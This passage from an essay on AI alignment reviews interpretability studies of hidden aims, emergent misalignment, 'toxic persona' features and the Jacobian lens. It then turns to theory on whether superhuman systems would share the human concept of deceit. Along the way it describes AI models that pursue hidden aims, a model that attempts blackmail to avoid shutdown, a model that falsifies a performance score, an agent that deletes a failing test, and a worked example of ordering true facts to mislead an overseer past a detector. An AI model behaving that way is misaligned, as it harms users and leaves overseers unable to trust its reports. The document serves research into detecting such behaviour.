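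Sheshadri and colleagues then analysed the replica with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature became active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote, and also on the documents that described these biases. These behaviours have little in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the shared feature is what one would expect if a single aim lay behind them.

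The evidence is thin. The same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama model, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. They also didn't suppress it to see whether all the behaviours stopped together, so they showed only that it accompanies the behaviours. A more direct test of whether the model aims to please reward models would be to tell it that they now dislike chocolate. If it has that aim, it should leave the chocolate out, and with the feature suppressed, the new information should make no difference.

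### Bad character as a shared direction

Training sometimes gives a model a broad trait that nobody planned. In 2025 Betley and co-workers found that a language model trained on examples of insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

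They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after this training. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment. Ten had a strong effect. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models named the character they were playing in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

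*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) also found that models trained on different bad examples converged on one direction for general misalignment, and it helps explain why. A model could learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but the researchers had to add a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers. Without the penalty, training favoured general misalignment, which fitted the examples better and was more stable. The natural abstraction hypothesis relies on this kind of pressure, since the broad category was more efficient to use than the narrow one.

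However, only models that began as copies of one network can share exactly the same direction. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar features in four models from three families (Llama, Qwen and two versions of Gemma). In all four, bad advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusing requests and for being an assistant.

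They also found features in each model that caused misalignment. One in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from training on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. But most of the features that changed had no clear connection with misalignment, and the researchers chose which to test by reading short descriptions. The models therefore resemble each other partly because the researchers selected features whose descriptions seemed relevant. Only about a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment, and the size of a feature's change did not predict its effect.

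The shared trait may also be less unified than the label "toxic persona" suggests. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features produced different kinds of misalignment from the same prompt. One made the model announce that everyone would worship it, another made it set rules for how men and women should behave, and the third made it call on people to mobilise.

These features began as representations of other people. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features, they found stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that models inherit such concepts from human writing. Before the training on bad advice, a model could use such a feature to understand a villain in a story, and afterwards it used the feature to answer users as itself. Since changing the feature changes the answers, the experiments support the claims that the trait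 has become the model's own and that it drives behaviour, at least while the model keeps up the character.

But a character trait is different from a goal, since two cruel people can want opposite things. The misaligned models mostly answered single questions. Advising one user to rob a bank and telling another that humans should be slaves are both things a villain would say, but they don't bring any particular outcome closer.

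To test whether such a model has a goal, researchers would have to give it a long task with several routes to an outcome a villain might want, then block whichever route it chose. If the model switched to another route, but stopped trying once researchers subtracted the toxic persona feature, it would have acquired a goal along with the trait.

After Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. An overseer who watched only for broad malice might miss a model like this.

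### Aims that a model can put into words

A model that has a goal may or may not be able to put it into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding what a model could put into words, even if it never does. The paper applies the method mainly to Anthropic's Claude models.

The lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces now or later. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ for the word at position t, and let h(final, t′) be those at the last layer for the same word or a later one. The lens for layer ℓ is the average

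J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. Multiplying the current activations by J(ℓ), and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say. For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. The model copied the sentence correctly, and in the middle of it the lens gave "orange".

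The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part made up of directions the lens can read and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but it mattered most for what the model reported. In one test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the lens part for that of a different item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

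Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the original model that had learned to please reward models. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted aim. So the model had some representation related to its aim even in conversations where the aim was irrelevant. It could have put this representation into words, although it had been trained not to mention the aim.

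Another of their results is a reason for caution about calling this representation a goal. They examined copies of a model saved at several stages as it learned to cheat on programming tasks. After it had learned to cheat, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked highly when it began to answer ordinary coding requests. These words already ranked highly in a copy that had read documents about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for cheating. Later training to cheat strengthened the signal. The words could therefore partly reflect what a model has read about systems like itself, and the same may be true of "reward" and "bias".

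A model can also represent a course of action without adopting it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens gave "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens also gave "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model stopped saying that the situation was a test and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is causal evidence about the model's belief that the situation wasn't real. The researchers didn't alter the direction for "survival", so the experiment leaves open whether the model was trying to preserve itself or completing a familiar story.

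The lens can sometimes help separate the model's own aims from a character's. When Sonnet 4.5 played someone other than Claude, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but they didn't when it answered as itself. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" ranked highly immediately afterwards, much more so than when they made it state a false fact or a preference that didn't suit someone else. The preference seems to have been the model's own, but it didn't control what the model wrote, since in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option.

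Their clearest evidence that something like an aim drives behaviour comes from honesty training. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with a reflection on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions, using transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. The model had to report on progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real, the training reduced its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the untrained model changed nothing. On a second test of honesty, removing the directions for such words reversed only part of the improvement.

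So in this case the model could have stated its concern with honesty, and the representation it would have used to do so also affected its behavior. One would hope to find this for a goal, though "consider whether this is honest" is closer to a principle that limits behavior than to an outcome the model is trying to bring about.

To reason through several steps without writing them down, a model seems to need the representations that the lens can read. Removing the strongest of these left Sonnet 4.5 able to judge whether a review was positive, but reduced its accuracy on questions that required silent reasoning to almost zero. An aim that a model uses to work out new plans would probably have to pass through these representations. The model could then put the aim into words, and an overseer could look for it even if the model denied having it.

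An aim that works more like a habit may not appear in the lens. When the model continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens until someone asked when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour could also become automatic with enough practice.

The lens can also express a concept only as single words or pieces of words. If a model had an aim that people have no word for, the lens might miss it or return a few loosely related words. Its readable output is therefore weak evidence that models have the same goals as people, or even divide goals up in the same way.

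Even when the lens gives suitable words, they don't show how the concepts relate to each other. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that contained the score. While the model typed the false figures, the lens gave "manipulation". From this word, an overseer would know that the figures were suspect, but not what the model's goal was. And if the coding agent that deleted a failing test had done so purely out of habit, the lens might show nothing, and the agent might be unable to explain why.

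## Whether superhuman systems would share the human concept of deceit

The language models in these experiments learned from human writing, and researchers could often check whether their output was true. A system far more capable than people might form concepts from evidence that no human has seen, and use those concepts in plans that people could not check. Such a system might not have a concept of deceit that people could recognise.

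### Why a better predictor should have the concept

A system benefits from predicting how people will react to what it tells them, as long as they can switch it off, cancel its contracts or sue its owner. People react badly to deceit, so a system that couldn't tell which messages they would consider deceitful would fail to predict many of their complaints.

Theorem 2 makes this argument more precise. Suppose two large groups of people judge which cases in the same long list are deceit. The list includes lies, honest mistakes and much in between. Let X₁ be one group's judgements and X₂ the other's. The two sets mostly agree because people share a pattern of judgement. Either group's judgements are enough to estimate this pattern, much as either half of a thousand rolls is enough to estimate a die's bias. Once the pattern is known, one group's judgements hardly help predict the other's. The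 pattern is therefore approximately a natural latent.

Suppose that a more capable system assigns the same probabilities to these judgements as people do, and that its own latent variables account for the link between the groups. Theorem 2 then implies that the human pattern is a function of the system's latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell allow people and the system to differ about any number of other observables.

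But people's judgements of deceit are facts about their opinions, so in this form the argument shows only that the system has the information to work out what people call deceit. Reaching the same conclusion about deceit itself would require other observables, such as what an agent tells different people and what it does afterwards. People are much worse at predicting these than at predicting each other's opinions, so a more capable system is less likely to agree with people.

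### When the system predicts better than people

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that a small disagreement about the observables can lead to an enormous difference in concepts. Its example is a channel that carries a million random bits. If the channel works, the output is identical to the input, and if it is broken, the output is unrelated to it. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken, but each allows a chance of about one in 10¹⁵ that the other is right.

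Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message. Bob's is empty, because he sees no connection between input and output to explain. Each latent satisfies both conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is roughly how much evidence it would take to persuade either of them of the other's view.

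Fifty bits can fit into a very short message. An AI system that had learned one decisive fact about a company might recognize a thousand transactions as parts of a single fraud, while its overseer thought they were unrelated.

One reader of the post doubted that this was a flaw in the theory, arguing that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment ought to change the concepts researchers use, even if it contains little information compared with the system they study. The reader also thought that people with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate set of concepts for each, then try to find out which hypothesis is true. If so, an overseer who takes the possibility of fraud seriously already has the concept the AI system would use and lacks only the evidence.

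The post offers two partial repairs. It constructs a different natural latent for each agent by resampling, which means redrawing each observable at random given the others. Alice and Bob still disagree about which values of these latents are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. The post also proves a general bound of this kind, which loosens as the number of variables grows.

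*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers the other repair, which concerns a weighted average of several predictive models. If a latent variable remains approximately natural however the weights change, then it is approximately natural in each model. The post's example is a firm that averages several models of share prices. If one of them just outputs random numbers, a latent variable for market conditions will not remain approximately natural under every set of weights. One could also average an overseer's predictions with an AI system's. If a latent variable for deceit remained approximately natural under every set of weights, it would be approximately natural for both of them, even though they predicted different things. But someone would first have to write down both sets of predictions as explicit probabilities.

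### A translation too long to use

Theorem 2 also requires the system's latent variables to make the observables independent. A single variable inside the system may not do this. Suppose it leaves 0.6 bits of the connection between X₁ and X₂ unexplained, and the human concept falls short of redundancy by 0.2 bits. The limit on the remaining uncertainty is then 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 1 bit. A yes-or-no judgement never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty, so this limit guarantees nothing about it. An overseer could include more of the system's internal state until little of the connection remained unexplained. But the larger that state is, the less it helps to know that the human concept is some function of it.

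In the discussion below *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives the extreme example of an AI system that, like Dennett's Martians, predicts people from physics alone, in this case by modelling the whole world as quantum fields. It could do well in an exam by simulating how the grader would react to each possible answer. It could mislead an overseer in much the same way, by simulating the effects of different sounds from its loudspeaker and making whichever ones led to its goal.

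Theorem 2 might well apply to this system, since the earlier state of the fields could account for the connections between later observables. But a translation of "deceit" would have to pick out brains, beliefs and intentions from a description of fields. Wentworth suggests that when concepts differ this much, a faithful translation might be too long to fit inside the system. If it did fit but was still very long, developers would need great precision to train the system to use it.

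He was playing devil's advocate, and no realistic computer could run such a simulation. In a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, a defender of the hypothesis argued that reasoning at the lowest level is accurate but takes a great deal of computation, while reasoning with poor abstractions takes little computation but leads to mistakes. Reasoning that is both accurate and computationally efficient has to use natural abstractions. Even a superhuman system has limited computing power, so it should use them too, though it may not need all the ones that people do.

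The example does count against one proposed safeguard, building a system with only the concepts of fundamental physics so that it would find people's psychology hard to model and exploit. With enough computing power, the system could manipulate people without modelling their psychology as such.

### Whether the concept depends on the observer

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when minds converge on the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. A tarantula that became president of Bulgaria would have no good concept of Bulgaria, because its brain is too small.

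Harwood's example for goals is a game on a grid of 6 × 6 black and white pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the 4 × 4 square inside it black. Even if the players are otherwise identical, Harwood expects the first to form concepts of the two halves and the second to form concepts of the rim and the inner square.

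The defender replied that minds with different senses and goals should still converge on the same concepts if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people could build instruments to detect them. If generally capable minds with different goals did not converge, he would count this as strong evidence against the hypothesis. On this view, greater capability should bring an AI system's concepts closer to ours, or at least make ours available to it.

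Another reader suggested putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict what the other would do, so the player who cared about the halves would also need the concepts of the rim and the middle. This is the better reply for deceit, because an AI system that deals with people is in a similar position. But the system has this reason to learn people's concepts only as long as people can affect its results.

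Harwood also discusses the dance that honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. People can understand the dance, which seems to support the hypothesis, but he points out that this took years of study and happened only because some people valued understanding bees. People might have to study a superhuman system's concepts in the same way, and the system might not want them to succeed.

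In a separate exchange, a critic raised a similar objection with Wentworth, that the pressure of a gas seems useless to someone who cares only where one particular molecule will be. Wentworth answered that without extremely precise measurements, such a person could predict the molecule's later position no better than the pressure, temperature and volume allow. The critic concluded that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can measure, and Wentworth agreed.

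The critic then asked why an AI system with a strange goal wouldn't also form strange concepts. Wentworth compared the system's situation to a game in which the players learn only near the end what counts as winning. Until then, they benefit from gathering resources and information and building tools that would help with almost any goal. He expects the AI systems that matter most to be general in this way, so he thinks learnability would hold for them as it does for people.

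A reader objected that this covers only the concepts a system needs to achieve its final goal, and that the goal itself could be arbitrary and require other concepts. For example, hardly anyone would invent the category of kosher animals unless they kept the rules or had to predict the behavior of people who did. And if a concept rests on many other unfamiliar concepts, a human may not have time to learn them all.

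For deceit, the dependence on measurement is a practical problem. An overseer may see only an agent's final report. A more capable system can compare that report with ten thousand earlier ones and notice which sentences tend to stop readers from asking more questions. It can then sort reports by a feature the overseer has never been able to observe.

### Yudkowsky's claim that the concepts will be alien

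In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI system doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts, and called it "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought this was true even of GPT-3, and that very little inside it would translate into anything people could understand. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at perhaps 10–20%. He adds that if human concepts had no faithful translation, a capable system would know that its goals and people's were bound to diverge, and so would have a reason to hide its intentions.

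Yudkowsky's 2024 comment on Wentworth's post was more moderate. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects concepts about possible actions to differ more from human ones, and what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, to differ most. A system that doesn't experience effort, he suggests, might lack the concept "easy to understand" and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them.

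The human concept of deceit is partly reflective. A system needs no self-knowledge to predict whether a fraudster believes what he tells his victims, because that is a fact about the fraudster. But whether a summary leaves out so much that it misleads depends on what human readers expect. One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that such expectations are still facts about the world for any system that has to predict people. An efficient model of people should therefore represent what they value, and even what they say they value but don't act on.

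This reply works less well when the system applies the concept to itself. It would have to decide which of its internal states count as beliefs or intentions to mislead, and those states may have no close human equivalent. A superhuman system could therefore agree with people in nearly every case about whether a human is lying, and still have no settled answer about whether its own messages are deceptive.

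Another commenter argued that a truly alien mind wouldn't be very dangerous at first. It couldn't learn physics from human textbooks or manipulate people effectively, so it would need decades of slow experiments to catch up. This is a good objection to the idea that a system could have entirely alien concepts and still exploit what people know. The objection doesn't apply to the system that simulates quantum fields, but only because that system has impossible amounts of computing power.

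A different sceptic expects very powerful AI systems to agree with each other but not with people, because they will all have found the same better way to model the world. The history of physics suggests that human concepts might survive anyway. General relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but it has to reduce to Newton's theory where that theory works. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an old theory's concept is guaranteed to carry over if it is a natural latent over things that the old theory predicted correctly, provided the new theory also accounts for how those things are related. The human concept of deceit could carry over for everyday lies, which people understand fairly well, but the guarantee doesn't cover forms of deceit that people have never been able to predict.

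Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether current training methods could reliably direct a system at a concept, even if the system had one that matched ours. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either.

### Three possible outcomes

A superhuman system might lack the concept of deceit altogether. It would then often fail to predict how people would react when they discovered the truth, unless it could simulate them in detail. A system that learns from human text and deals with people seems unlikely to lack the concept, since it has both the evidence to learn it and a reason to do so. A system that works on something like chip design and hardly ever has to predict a person's behavior could more plausibly lack it.

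The system might instead use the concept of deceit to predict human opinion but plan in other terms, like the AI system that planned around delays at a laboratory. It could correctly answer whether people would call a certain plan deceptive, but it might never consider the question unless someone asked.

In the discussion of Wentworth's quantum example, one commenter argued that this could be dangerous. While an overseer is present, the system is predicting what a real person would accept, and that person's reaction can prove it wrong. When nobody will ever look, whether a person would accept something becomes a hypothetical question, and the system has to answer it using whatever stand-in for the overseer it formed during training. For example, it may have learned that deceit is what people object to when they find out, in which case it wouldn't count a lie that nobody will ever discover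 as deceit.

An overseer could still use such a model of opinion by describing one of the system's plans to the system and reading from its activations how it predicts well-informed people would judge the plan. The overseer would first have to describe the plan accurately, which is difficult when the plan consists of weights in a graph.

In the third outcome, the system has the human concept along with finer distinctions that people have no words for. Suppose a system's goal is to get a manager to release a program that has passed five tests and failed five. She will release it if she is at least 90% sure it is safe. She starts at even odds. Each pass doubles her odds that the program is safe and each failure halves them, so she would end at 50% if she gave all ten results equal weight.

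The system has learned that she gives only a quarter of the usual weight to any result after the fifth. It could list the tests by date, which happens to put all the passes first, or by name, which puts all the failures first. If it lists them by date, her odds double five times, then fall by the equivalent of 1.25 halvings, ending at 2³·⁷⁵ to 1, or about 93%, and she releases the program. If it lists them by name, she ends at about 7%.

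Both lists are complete, and every statement in them is true. Some people would call the choice deceptive, because the system intended to make her far more confident than the evidence justified. Others would say that she had all the facts, and that a list has to be in some order. English has loose words for this, such as "spin" and "framing". The system might have a precise variable for how much a reader's decision depends on the order of the facts, and separate variables for the effects of the time of day or of what the reader had just seen.

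If the human concept is a function of these finer ones, the system can identify which of its messages people would call deceptive. It could avoid sending those messages and still bring about many of the decisions that serve its goals. A detector trained on human labels would probably not flag the list of tests, since the list is accurate and complete.

But the distinction in this example takes only a few paragraphs to explain. An overseer who had learned it could show several managers the same results in different orders and check whether their decisions changed. The hope is that most of the system's finer concepts would be as easy to learn once someone pointed them out. If they depended on long chains of other new concepts, people might never learn them.

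The table suggests how researchers might tell the three outcomes apart.

| What the system has | Its predictions of what people will call deceit | A probe for the human concept, read while the system plans |
|---|---|---|
| No concept of deceit | Poor in unfamiliar cases, unless it simulates people in detail | No signal |
| A model of human opinion | Good | A signal only when people's opinions affect the plan |
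| The human concept and finer distinctions | Good | A signal for deceit, but the same one for several different kinds |

### Evidence from chess

Chess programs have been stronger than any human for decades, so researchers can already compare superhuman concepts with human ones in that game. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In 2022 McGrath and co-authors trained probes on its activations and found many of the concepts that human players use. AlphaZero can't have inherited these concepts from human text, as a language model could have. This is evidence for convergence, though stronger for some concepts than others. A probe could compute which side has more pieces almost directly from the board, so finding that concept in the network shows little.

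Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They developed a method for extracting these concepts, then taught four top grandmasters using positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero encodes some knowledge that people lack but can learn. The result supports the learnability part of the natural abstraction hypothesis in a case where the system was much stronger than the people learning from it.

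Four players make a small sample. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that the method could extract, so we can't tell from the study how many others were out of reach. And a player can learn to find the right move in a certain kind of position without forming the same concept as the program.

Chess also meets most of Harwood's conditions for agreement. AlphaZero and a grandmaster work from the same board, follow the same rules and have the same goal of winning. Because both sides can see the whole position, AlphaZero never had to model an opponent's false beliefs about it. When it looked ahead, it assumed that its opponent judged positions as it did. It could therefore become superhuman at a competitive game without any concept of deceit.

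### Evidence from persuasion

Persuasion is much closer to deceit, and AI systems have recently overtaken experts at that too, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI system or a human tried to persuade someone of a position on a political issue. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn large bonuses. Compared with a non-political chat, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

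In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to a charity. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The experiments suggest that the AI systems won because they wrote more, replied faster and made more checkable claims, not because they understood people in finer terms than the debaters did. A finer understanding would have been evidence for the outcome in which a system has concepts that people lack. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed,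 the systems did no better than debaters who had been through two coaching sessions. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12.

The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, accounting for 75% of the variation. This suggests that false claims also helped to persuade people, but it doesn't establish that the AI systems were deceiving anyone. In the political experiments, the researchers had instructed the systems to persuade by providing information. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the claims were accurate, but not whether the systems believed them. A false claim could have been a lie, a mistake or something the system produced without any settled belief. The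 people in the study had also agreed to take part in the conversations, and the systems had no known hidden aim.

The study does give reason to doubt the human labels from which a system might learn the concept of deceit. After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Some of the inaccurate claims may have been honest mistakes, so people weren't necessarily wrong about who had lied. But they evidently couldn't tell which claims were false, which makes it hard to recognise a lie. Training a system to avoid such accusations would mostly teach it what makes people suspicious.
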